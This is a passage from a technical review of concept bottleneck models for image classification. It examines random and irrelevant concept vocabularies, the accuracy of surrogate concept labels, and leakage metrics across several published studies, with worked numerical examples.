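The theorem depends on k, the total number of concepts, which can be large even when the NEC is low. For example, the model in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses 253 different concepts on CUB and 2,343 on ImageNet when its NEC is 5.

A low NEC blocks the exact recovery described above, because W W_c⁺ generally has no zeros. If a class could use only five random concepts fixed in advance, the factor 1 − k/d for CLIP-RN50 would be 1 − 5/1,024, or about 0.995, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. But training can select different concepts for each class from all 512 or 4,096 rows of W_c.

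Suppose that recognizing a class requires a particular direction in a two-dimensional embedding space. If the concept layer contains only one random direction, it will probably be far from the right one. If it contains 180 directions spaced one degree apart, one of them is always within half a degree of the right one. With hundreds of dimensions, even thousands of random directions leave large gaps, but the best of them are still much more useful than a typical one.

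To calculate how large the benefit can be in an idealised case, suppose that each of 200 species forms a very tight cluster, and that a species' normalised score for each random concept is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The final layer gives species A five weights of +1 or −1, with each sign chosen to make that concept's contribution to A's score positive.

- With five concepts picked blindly, A's class score averages 4.0. The same weights give the other species scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.24, so about 7 of the 199 others would score at least 4.0.
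- If training can pick the five concepts for which A has the most extreme scores out of 512, A's class score is about 14. This is more than six standard deviations above the average, so it is very unlikely that any other species would score as high.
- With 4,096 random concepts to choose from, A's score rises to about 17.

Each class uses five concepts in all three cases. Increasing the total number of concepts from five to 512 makes most of the difference, and then multiplying it by eight adds much less.

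The same calculation shows why tight clusters matter. Suppose only 10% of the variance of each score is between species, and the rest is between photographs of the same species. With the best five of 512 concepts, A's photographs would average about 4.5, and about 2% of the photographs of other species would score higher. Since there are 199 other species, these higher-scoring photographs would outnumber A's photographs.

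Having more concepts to choose from may also explain why the random projection did better than LM4CV on all four datasets with CLIP-RN50, even though LM4CV's concepts were learned for the task. At NEC 5, all 1,000 ImageNet classes had to share LM4CV's five concepts, and its accuracy was 3.77%. With the random projection, each class used an average of five concepts from a pool of 4,096, and accuracy was 18.04%.

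A comparison at the same NEC can therefore favour the model with more concepts to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues tried only one size of random layer for each dataset and backbone, while Schmalwasser and colleagues varied the size without fixing the NEC. Neither experiment shows how much of the 68.91% on CUB depends on having 512 random concepts instead of LF-CBM's 211.

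## Random words and unrelated vocabularies as test concepts

Another control builds the concept layer in the normal way and changes only the words, so the layer's weights are still connected to language, unlike random weights. For example, the list might contain "mancipatio", a Roman procedure for transferring property, instead of "orange legs". The concept layer then scores each photograph's similarity to "mancipatio" using CLIP or another vision-language model. If the classifier is just as accurate with the new words, its accuracy is not evidence that the original words were well chosen.

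The text encoder turns any string into an embedding, so even a nonsense word scores higher on some photographs than on others. A word from an unrelated subject can also be relevant. For example, the Roman-law vocabulary described below includes "handle", and many household objects have visible handles.

### Random English phrases

Yan and colleagues made random concepts by combining one to five words drawn from the entire English vocabulary. They computed CLIP similarities for these phrases and trained the same kind of dense linear classifier on them as on GPT-3's phrases. The backbone was CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, whose embeddings have 512 entries. Besides CUB and the two CIFAR datasets, they used datasets of flowers, dishes, pet breeds, car models and the 397 animal classes of ImageNet:

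| Dataset | 4 random | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 random | 512 from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Flowers | 3.33% | 28.92% | 90.20% | 90.78% |
| Dishes | 7.79% | 16.23% | 82.65% | 82.50% |
| Pet breeds | 14.31% | 28.07% | 83.61% | 86.01% |
| Car models | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
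| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

(For flowers, dishes and pet breeds, the larger sets contain as many phrases as GPT-3 had supplied, not 512.)

With four phrases, GPT-3's phrases are on average 13 points more accurate than random ones. With the large sets, the average gap is less than one point, and the random phrases are slightly more accurate on dishes. On CUB, Yan and colleagues found that 256 random phrases were still competitive, but accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

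They suspect that the embeddings of random phrases are nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles to one another). If 512 phrases have orthogonal embeddings, their scores preserve everything in a 512-entry image embedding. Any 512 linearly independent directions would also allow exact recovery, but recovery is much harder when the directions are close together. For example, if two phrases have the scores z₁ and z₁ + 0.01z₂, the final layer can recover z₂ only by giving them weights of −100 and 100, and training may never reach weights that large.

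Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They made a set of similar phrases by putting one to three random colours in front of "wings". In small sets these phrases did better than random ones, but in large sets they did worse, even though wing colour is relevant to birds and most random words are not. So in a large set, variety among the phrases seems to matter more than relevance.

The results for four phrases exaggerate the value of GPT-3's wording, because Yan and colleagues compared their method with random phrases chosen without a search. Their method uses the class labels to search for a good set of phrases, which greatly improves accuracy when the set is this small. On CUB, eight GPT-3 phrases found by the search gave 31.67% accuracy, while eight drawn at random from the same pool gave 7.02%. A fairer control would also search a pool of random phrases.

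Changing the request to GPT-3 gives a better idea of how much the wording matters in a small set. With eight phrases on CUB, asking for "useful" features of each species gave 31.67%, and asking for "useless" ones gave 19.64%. Asking for random visual features of birds in general gave 5.85%, although that single question probably also produced fewer phrases to search than the 200 species-specific ones.

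However, the phrases don't have to be written for the task. Yan and colleagues replaced the CUB pool with phrases that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 32 of these gave 60.41% accuracy, compared with 60.27% for the original pool. ImageNet includes many birds, so the search could find suitable phrases in the larger pool.

### Roman law and random strings

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used vocabularies much less related to the images. One was a list of 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random lowercase letters, such as "qkfns". For the other, they took nouns, adjectives and verbs from Wikipedia's text on Roman law and removed redundant terms. They compared both lists with the concepts GPT-3 had generated for LF-CBM.

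The main dataset was ImageNet100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. SAIL, a vision-language model, measured the similarity between each image and each concept. A concept layer learned to predict these similarities from the embedding of a ResNet-50 backbone, and a final linear layer predicted the class from these predictions.

Models with a linear concept layer exceeded 85% accuracy with either meaningless vocabulary, compared with 91.30% for a linear probe on the same backbone. The top concepts in one explanation were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle". Tapli and colleagues attribute the result to two linear layers collapsing into one, and they recommend testing every new CBM with irrelevant concepts.

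Their remedy is to make the concept layer non-linear by using two linear layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer stays linear. When they trained this model with random strings instead of relevant concepts, its accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points and varied more across ten runs with different starting weights. The linear model's accuracy hardly changed.

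The non-linear model scored about 85.5% with relevant concepts, so even with the ReLU it must have scored around 60% with random strings like "qkfns", well above the 1% that guessing would give.

This model also had help from a technique called knowledge distillation. An extra term in the loss pulls its class scores towards those of the linear probe. An ablation with relevant concepts separates the two changes:

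| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The ReLU lowers the score by about five points, and distillation recovers around three of them. But distillation rewards the model for copying the probe's class scores, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that the top concepts of distilled models look highly relevant but that someone still needs to test these models for leakage and for label information encoded outside the declared concepts.

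### What the 25-point fall measures

Tapli and colleagues argue that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concept space. Accuracy could also have fallen because similarities to random strings are harder to predict.

SAIL's similarity between an image and a phrase is the dot product of their embeddings, apart from a normalisation that the final layer can undo. If e is SAIL's embedding of the image and T is a matrix with one row per phrase, the concept layer has to predict T e. It sees only the backbone's embedding z. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is

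T m(z)

where m(z) is the average of e over all images with that z. The vocabulary affects only T. If there are at least as many phrases as entries in e, and their embeddings are linearly independent enough to cover every direction, a linear final layer can recover m(z) from the scores. This works for random strings as well as for relevant phrases, and it doesn't matter whether m is linear. A perfectly trained non-linear concept layer would therefore give the final layer the same information with either vocabulary.

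Real concept layers make errors, and these can do more damage when the phrases have similar embeddings. Let e have two entries, e₁ and e₂. Two relevant phrases have the scores e₁ and e₂, while two random strings have these scores:

- s₁ = e₁ + e₂
- s₂ = e₁ + 0.9e₂

The final layer can recover e₂ as 10 × (s₁ − s₂). But if the predicted s₁ is 0.1 too high and the predicted s₂ is 0.1 too low, the recovered value is off by 2. With the relevant phrases, an error of 0.1 stays an error of 0.1. The elastic net penalty is also large for weights of 10 and −10.

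A linear concept layer is less vulnerable because its scores are linear functions of z even when it predicts the similarities badly. The final layer can therefore combine those scores into a classifier close to the linear probe.

The fall is therefore good evidence that the vocabulary affects this non-linear model's accuracy, which makes accuracy more useful for detecting a very bad concept list. The fall is weak evidence that the model uses its concepts according to their meaning. Tapli and colleagues could separate the two explanations by measuring how well the concept layer predicts SAIL's similarities on new images for each vocabulary. They could also train larger concept layers on more images. If the gap shrank as the predictions improved, much of it would come from how hard the targets are to predict.

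### Measuring a vocabulary by its entropy

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a vocabulary before training a bottleneck. They assume that a good explanation is sparse, so a suitable vocabulary should have a few concepts that respond strongly to each image. The measure, which they call the goodness of concepts, takes the normalised similarities for one image and keeps the 100 highest, c₁ to c₁₀₀. A softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

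p_k = exp(c_k) / Σ_j exp(c_j)

The entropy of these numbers is

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

and the result for a dataset is the average over its images. A lower value is better. The minimum is 0, when one concept has all the weight, and the maximum is ln 100 = 4.605, when all 100 concepts have equal weight. A second version averages the similarities over all images of a class before computing the entropy.

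With SAIL, the entropy for ImageNet100 was 3.660 for relevant concepts, 4.504 for Roman law and 4.565 for random strings. The exponential of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted concepts that would have the same entropy, which is about 39 for the relevant concepts, 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. The ranking was the same when 10 or 250 concepts were kept instead of 100.

The separation is much weaker on CUB, where the relevant vocabulary is a set of human-labelled attributes. Its entropy is 4.305, equivalent to about 74 equally weighted concepts, even though people chose these attributes to describe birds. A bird has many visible attributes at once, so accurate scores may be spread across many of them.

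It also depends heavily on the vision-language model. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* repeats the measurement with CLIP and two similar models, FLAIR and SigLIP. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Model | Relevant | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100 | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| ImageNet100 | FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.565 |
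| ImageNet100 | SigLIP | 4.494 | 4.534 | 4.522 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Places365 | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Places365 | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

The supplement reports lower entropy for Roman law than for the relevant concepts in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, which contradicts its claim of a clear separation across all datasets and models. With CLIP, which most label-free bottlenecks use, the two entropies differ by only 0.001 on ImageNet100, and Roman law has the lower entropy on both CUB and Places365.

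Keeping the top 100 concepts doesn't fully remove the effect of vocabulary size either. Tapli and colleagues report a CUB vocabulary of 370 concepts, so the top 100 include more than a quarter of it, but only 4% of the 2,500 random strings. If every score were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.42 for the top 100 of 370 and 4.51 for the top 100 of 2,500. This 0.09 difference is about as large as the one between human attributes and random strings with CLIP on CUB (4.456 against 4.542). It is far too small to explain SAIL's results on ImageNet100, where the relevant vocabulary, with 4,751 concepts, is the larger one.

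Tapli and colleagues also tried using entropy to clean a vocabulary that was 75% CUB attributes and 25% random strings. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random strings made up 17.9% of the removed concepts, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. They consider this a success, but about 25% of randomly removed concepts should be random strings, matching their share of the vocabulary. If the percentages are right, the entropy method removed fewer random strings than expected by chance.

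Low entropy does not mean that the scores are correct. If two photographs swapped their lists of scores, the average entropy would stay the same, although each list would now describe the wrong bird. A model that gave "red head" by far the highest score for every blue bird could also have very low entropy.

### Matching the control to the original vocabulary

A control vocabulary is easiest to interpret when it has as many concepts as the original. Yan and colleagues matched the sizes, but Tapli and colleagues compared 4,751 relevant concepts with 2,500 random strings on ImageNet100. Filters like LF-CBM's can also remove more concepts from one list than from the other, so researchers need to compare the counts after filtering. If a search selects the original phrases, the same search should select the control phrases.

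Phrase length and form matter because a text encoder may treat a single non-word differently from a caption-like phrase, regardless of meaning. GPT-3's phrases for CUB include "brownish head with yellow supercilium (eyebrow) and white throat", which is longer than anything in the two vocabularies of Tapli and colleagues. One could keep the form and change the content, for example by turning "a long, tapered tail" into "a long, tapered verdict". One could also classify birds with phrases written for cars, such as "tailgate at rear end". Car phrases describe visible things, so this control would test relevance without also testing whether the encoder can handle nonsense.

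The final layers also need the same sparsity. Wang and Paschke found that a stronger elastic net penalty generally lowered the accuracy of a CBM with 60 meaningless concepts on CIFAR-10. A control with a dense layer may therefore make a vocabulary look less important than it would be in a sparse model. Yan and colleagues used a dense layer, so every class had to share their set of four phrases. A useful addition would let each class choose about five phrases from a large random vocabulary, as in the random-projection experiments at NEC 5.

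Researchers should train the models for both vocabularies with the same losses and put the same effort into tuning each. Tapli and colleagues set their learning rates separately for each dataset, but a rate that suits GPT-3's concepts may not suit random strings, which could account for part of the 25 points. Researchers should also repeat the control with several random vocabularies, because changing only the starting weights doesn't test whether a different list of strings would do better.

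## Testing concept scores and leakage against known concept labels

Researchers need true concept labels to check whether a concept score, such as the one for "orange legs", is right for a given photograph. A vocabulary of random strings can't show this, although it can show that a classifier does not need meaningful concept names. The true labels also let researchers check whether the scores reveal more about the class than the concepts themselves do.

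### Shapes with exact labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared concept scores with true labels on the synthetic Elements dataset. Each object in it has a shape, a colour and a texture (for example, a red striped square), and the labels for these attributes are exact. The backbone was a small network trained to recognise objects in images containing several. It stayed frozen while the bottlenecks learned to sort single-object images into 36 classes.

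The table below shows the share of concept labels that each concept layer got right. It also shows the class accuracy with the usual trained final layer and with an oracle head, a final classifier fixed to the correct rule.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
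| LF-CBM | true labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| LF-CBM | DINOv3, used in the same way as CLIP | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All five models classify almost perfectly with a trained final layer, so class accuracy doesn't show that three of them have poor concept scores. With the oracle head, accuracy falls from 99% to 54% for LF-CBM with CLIP labels and from 100% to 4% for VLG-CBM, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

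Among the three models with surrogate labels, VLG-CBM has the best concept accuracy but by far the worst result under the oracle head. This is possible because concept accuracy depends on whether each score is on the right side of a threshold, while the class can depend on which score is highest. Suppose there are three colours, the threshold is 0.5, and the oracle head picks the colour with the highest score. Two concept layers score a red object:

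| | red | blue | green | Correct labels | Colour picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 of 3 | red |
| Layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | blue |

Layer 2 has the higher concept accuracy because it predicts that every colour is absent, which is right for two colours out of three. The same can happen with a whole concept set. If the 36 classes came from four colours, three shapes and three textures, each object would have three of the ten concepts. A layer that predicted every concept absent would then have 70% concept accuracy but give the oracle head no information for telling the classes apart. VLG-CBM's result fits this pattern, since Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO struggled to detect concepts that were present.

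### Random and systematic label errors

LF-CBM got 98% of the concepts right when trained on labels of which random noise had corrupted a quarter, but only 56% when trained on CLIP's labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error in the labels.

Take a single concept. Let z be an image's embedding, p the concept layer's score, c the true label and c̃ the surrogate label. For a linear layer with squared error, or with a sigmoid and cross-entropy, training on the surrogate labels stops when

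average of (p − c̃) z = 0

Training on the true labels would stop when the average of (p − c) z is zero. At the weights learned from the surrogate labels, this average is

average of (p − c) z = average of (p − c̃) z + average of (c̃ − c) z

The first term on the right is zero, which leaves the average of (c̃ − c) z. If this is also zero, the layer is optimal for the true labels too, even though some of its training labels were wrong. The condition holds when the label errors have no systematic relationship with any entry of the embedding. (LF-CBM's own loss, based on cubed similarities, is not one of the losses in this derivation, so the result is only a rough guide to that model.)

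Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that marks "boat" whenever it detects water. If 1,000 photographs of empty water, all with similar embeddings, are labelled "boat", there are no correct labels to offset the error, so the concept layer learns to detect water. More photographs of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

Random errors do much less damage. Suppose a quarter of the labels for "red" flip at random. Then 75% of the red objects and 25% of the others have the label "red", so the best possible scores are 0.75 and 0.25, whereas faithful scores would be 1 and 0. The errors move every score towards the middle without changing the order, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates red objects from the rest. This is why the oracle head still reached 98%.

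### Limits of the Elements experiment

VLG-CBM's 4% is probably a poor predictor of its performance on photographs. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failures to the unfamiliar shapes on white backgrounds. The detector labelled a few concepts perfectly, including "triangle" and "blue".

Their measure of systematic error is also hard to reconcile with the oracle results. For each concept, they average the absolute correlations between the label errors and every entry of the embedding. Grounding DINO has the lowest average, 0.142, followed by CLIP with 0.152 and DINOv3 with 0.155, so they call Grounding DINO the preferred source of labels by this criterion. The oracle head gives the opposite ranking. The correlations are close together, and a correlation does not depend on how large the errors are, so a labelling model could make many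 more errors than the others and still have the lowest average.

They also report that the correlations practically vanish for randomly flipped labels. This is surprising if the errors keep their sign. A flip can only raise the label of an absent concept or lower the label of a present one, so an embedding entry that tracks the concept should correlate negatively with the errors.

Another measure is the cosine similarity between each row of W_c and the direction learned from true labels. For LF-CBM with random noise, the average cosine is 0.02, which would suggest that its directions are unrelated to the correct ones, yet 98% of its concept labels are right. A low cosine is not evidence that a concept is wrong, because different weights can produce the same scores when the entries of an embedding carry overlapping information. For example, if the first two entries are always equal, the weights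 (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores, but their cosine is zero.

### Surrogate labels on photographs

Grounding DINO does much better on birds. In their own check on CUB, Srivastava and colleagues found that about 72% of the concepts it marked as present were there (precision), and that it found about 97% of the concepts that were present (recall).

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, made a similar check on three datasets. Shapes3D consists of computer-generated scenes with a single object, and has 42 concepts such as shape and colour. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as hair colour and glasses. For CUB they used the usual 112 attributes. They compared the true labels with labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images:

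| Source of labels | Shapes3D: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models do poorly on Shapes3D, which supports the view that synthetic images are unusually hard for them. But their results are also mediocre on CelebA, which consists of ordinary photographs of faces.

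The two studies report different precision for Grounding DINO on CUB, 0.72 in one and 0.97 in the other. VLG-CBM's class lists may partly explain the difference. If Grounding DINO searches a photograph only for concepts that the bird's species has, nearly everything it detects will count as correct, and precision will be high regardless of how well it recognizes those concepts in the image. The two studies' concept sets may also differ.

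CUB's human labels are a weak standard. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compared the majority-vote labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, and on only 84% when the annotator was certain.

If the annotators were right, a concept layer that reported exactly what each photograph shows would score about 82% against the majority-vote labels. This is not an exact limit, because some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. An ordinary CBM trained on these labels scored 94.8%, which it could do by inferring attributes from the species. Near-perfect concept accuracy on CUB may therefore reflect this inference as well as correct detection of what is in the photograph.

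### How a score can carry more than its concept

A correct score can also leak information about the class, like the score for "orange legs" that was 1.02 for one orange-legged species and 0.98 for another. Two papers from 2021 showed that trained CBMs leak. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that jointly trained CBMs encode information about the class beyond the concepts. They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that influence a score. Some of these maps highlighted the whole bird for wing pattern or leg colour.

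Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that graded concept scores can contain class information that on-off predictions lack. One way to expose this leakage is to keep only concepts that should be useless for the task. Suppose the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and no image shows either digit. The true concept labels are then the same for every image, so they cannot help. But if the score for "is a 4" is 0.10 for a 2 and 0.03 for a 7, a classifier can use that difference. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage.

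### The gap between predicted and true concepts

Debole and colleagues extend this test to datasets where nobody knows in advance which concepts are useless. They sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. Then they train two linear classifiers to predict the class from the first ℓ concepts, one using the model's scores and one using the true labels. They measure each classifier with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and compute

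gap_ℓ = F1 from predicted concepts − F1 from true concepts

They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k and combine the gaps:

LEAK = (1 / (k Z)) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 from true concepts, and it gives LEAK a maximum of 1. For example, let a model have three concepts:

| Concepts used | F1 from predicted concepts | F1 from true concepts | Gap counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
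| first 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| all 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |

The average counted gap is 0.117 and Z is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, so LEAK is 0.35. With all three concepts, the model's scores do worse than the true labels, so comparing only the complete sets would have missed the leakage.

Debole and colleagues gave every model the same human-written concept names, so a badly chosen vocabulary cannot explain the results. The models predicted whether the object was a red pill in Shapes3D, the person's recorded gender in CelebA, and the bird's species in CUB. The comparison includes an ordinary CBM trained on human or exact labels and another trained on LLaVA's answers. Concept AUC should be the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, averaged over concepts.

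| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | CBM, true labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Shapes3D | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Shapes3D | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3D | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | CBM, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
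| CelebA | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | CBM, human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| CUB | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Class F1 is often a poor guide to concept AUC. On CelebA, all the models predict the class at least as well as the CBM trained on human labels, but their concepts match the true labels much less closely. Among the models trained on a foundation model's labels, only VLG-CBM on CUB achieves a good concept AUC, which is consistent with Grounding DINO's high precision and recall on that dataset.

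The AUC values are puzzlingly low. Random scores would give 0.5, so an average of 0.17 would mean that concepts usually score higher when they are absent, and reversing every score would raise the average to 0.83. The published values may be on some other scale, so they are safer for comparing models than for judging how good any one model is.

The LEAK values also need careful interpretation. Debole and colleagues warn that a model with low class accuracy tends to get a low LEAK, because its concept scores contain little class information of any kind. This is probably why VLG-CBM gets only 0.06 on Shapes3D, where its class F1 is 0.52. The comparison is fairer on CelebA, where every model predicts the class well. There, LEAK ranges from 0.42 to 0.99 for the models supervised by foundation models, compared with 0.41 for human labels. Leakage therefore occurs even with human labels, but it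 was about twice as high with labels from Grounding DINO and LLaVA.

On CUB, LEAK is close to zero for all the models that use foundation models, but this may not be evidence that their scores leak little. The majority-vote labels give each species its own combination of attributes. If Debole and colleagues used these labels, which are standard for the 112 attributes, a classifier given enough true concepts can identify the species from them. Predicted concepts can hardly do better, so almost all the gaps will be zero or negative however much the scores leak.

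Debole and colleagues also measured how specific each score is to a single concept. They trained a model to predict the true concepts from the scores and looked at which scores it relied on. Disentanglement, the resulting measure, is 1 if every score is useful for only one concept and 0 if every score is equally useful for all of them. On Shapes3D it was 0.99 with true labels and at most 0.28 with labels from foundation models. On CUB, VLG-CBM reached 0.60, compared with 0.75 for human labels and at most 0.27 for the others. Across models and datasets, disentanglement correlated strongly with concept AUC but not with LEAK, so a test of concept accuracy cannot replace a test for leakage.

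### Measuring leakage with information theory

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage without training extra classifiers. They use entropy, H, which measures uncertainty, and mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For concept i, with predicted score ĉ_i, true label c_i and class y, the concepts-task leakage is

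CTL_i = | I(ĉ_i, y) / H(y) − I(c_i, y) / H(y) |

The interconcept leakage does the same for a pair of concepts:

ICL_ij = | I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)) |

Averaging over concepts or pairs gives a score for the whole model. Parisini and colleagues use cancer diagnosis to illustrate leakage between concepts. A tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread) are correlated but defined separately. If the model's score for grade also encodes the stage, a doctor can no longer interpret it as a measure of grade alone.

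The example of bird species with orange legs illustrates CTL. Species A and B have orange legs, C does not, and all three are equally common. Uncertainty about the species is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The true label for "orange legs" separates C from the other two, which provides 0.92 bits, or 58% of the total. The leaky scores 1.02, 0.98 and 0 provide 100% because they fully identify the species, so CTL is 0.42.

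Suppose that the score for "orange legs" is the same for every photograph. It provides no information about the species, yet CTL is |0 − 0.58| = 0.58, higher than for the leaky score. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a useless concept score looks like a leaking one. This matters little when concept scores are almost perfectly accurate, as they are in many of Parisini and colleagues' experiments, but CTL could be misleading for a label-free bottleneck whose scores are often wrong. LEAK avoids the problem because it counts only positive gaps.

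Parisini and colleagues tested their two leakage scores, CTL and ICL, on three synthetic datasets with true concept labels. Both scores were consistent with zero for CBMs that cannot leak because they pass only on-off concepts to a separately trained final classifier. Models with nearly identical concept and class accuracy differed clearly in CTL and ICL. When true concept values replaced the models' predicted ones, CTL predicted the loss of accuracy better than an earlier measure, the oracle impurity score. The impurity score was above zero even for the models that cannot leak, and it varied a lot between repeated measurements. So the impurity scores that Debole and colleagues report for their models are weak evidence.

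Three conditions increased leakage in the experiments. Removing about a third of the concepts, which left too few for the task, increased it in all nine comparisons. Using a linear final layer for a task that is not a linear function of the concepts increased it in seven of nine. Graded scores also leaked more than on-off ones. Label-free bottlenecks usually have graded scores and a linear final layer, and a language model's concept list may be incomplete. But Parisini and colleagues trained the concept and class predictions of their leaking models together, which directly rewards leakage. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM finish training the concept layer before the final layer, so they could leak more or less than the models in these experiments.

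Schmalwasser and colleagues applied another leakage measure, NICC, to their post-hoc CBMs on Elements. The model trained on true labels from the task had no concept error and a NICC of 0.56, while a model trained on unrelated patterns had a concept error of 0.49 and a NICC of 0.41. By this measure, the model with the perfect concept layer leaked more, because its trained final layer could still use extra information in the scores.

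### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* examines how much of a CBM's accuracy its concepts can explain. It covers models trained on human labels, not label-free ones. As a reference, it trains classifiers on what annotators recorded for each photograph, not the image itself. The best classifier identifies the species 37.5% of the time, while CBMs commonly exceed 70%. A faithful model might do somewhat better than 37.5%, because each photograph had only one annotator and an image can show finer differences than a yes-or-no label, but the gap is still large.

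One possible explanation is that a model bypasses its concept scores. To test this, the audit fits a new linear classifier to the scores and compares its accuracy with the model's own. The difference is 3.6 points for an ordinary CBM trained on majority-vote labels. It is 7.2 points for a concept embedding model, which passes a whole vector per concept to the final classifier, and rises to 15.3 points with labels for individual photographs. A label-free bottleneck without a direct path cannot bypass its scores.

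The class information can also be in the scores themselves. The audit investigates this by changing one design choice at a time and measuring how well a linear classifier can identify the species from the scores. The main change is to the backbone. An ordinary network draws on most or all of the photograph for each feature, while a BagNet computes each feature from a small square patch. These models all learned from majority-vote labels:

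| Area behind each feature | Concept training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image | concept labels only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concept labels only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | concept labels only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concept labels only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concept and species labels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

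Limiting features to patches of 33 × 33 pixels lowers species accuracy by 29 points, to near the 37.5% reference. Also training on species labels raises species accuracy by 12 points but lowers concept accuracy by 20. In this audit, the main source of class information is therefore features from beyond the local patch, followed by training on species labels.

The audit does not assign a share of the accuracy to each source, and one can't be calculated from its numbers. Changing the backbone may alter more than the area it draws on, and the audit did not test every combination of settings. Some of the 29 points were also lost because a small patch can miss legitimate evidence, such as a shape or a pattern that extends across the wing. The steady fall in concept accuracy as patches shrink is consistent with this.

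The patches also show which part of the bird produced each score. For the 33-pixel model trained on majority-vote labels, the strongest response was near the right place 80% of the time for head concepts, but only 18% of the time for body concepts. Even though it could see only small patches, the model often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. This works because every photograph of a species has the same labels, and the head identifies the species well. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

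Blurring part of the bird gives a similar test for models without patches. When the audit blurred the part that a concept describes, the concept embedding model's scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than when it blurred a random area. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would not have shown a user why.

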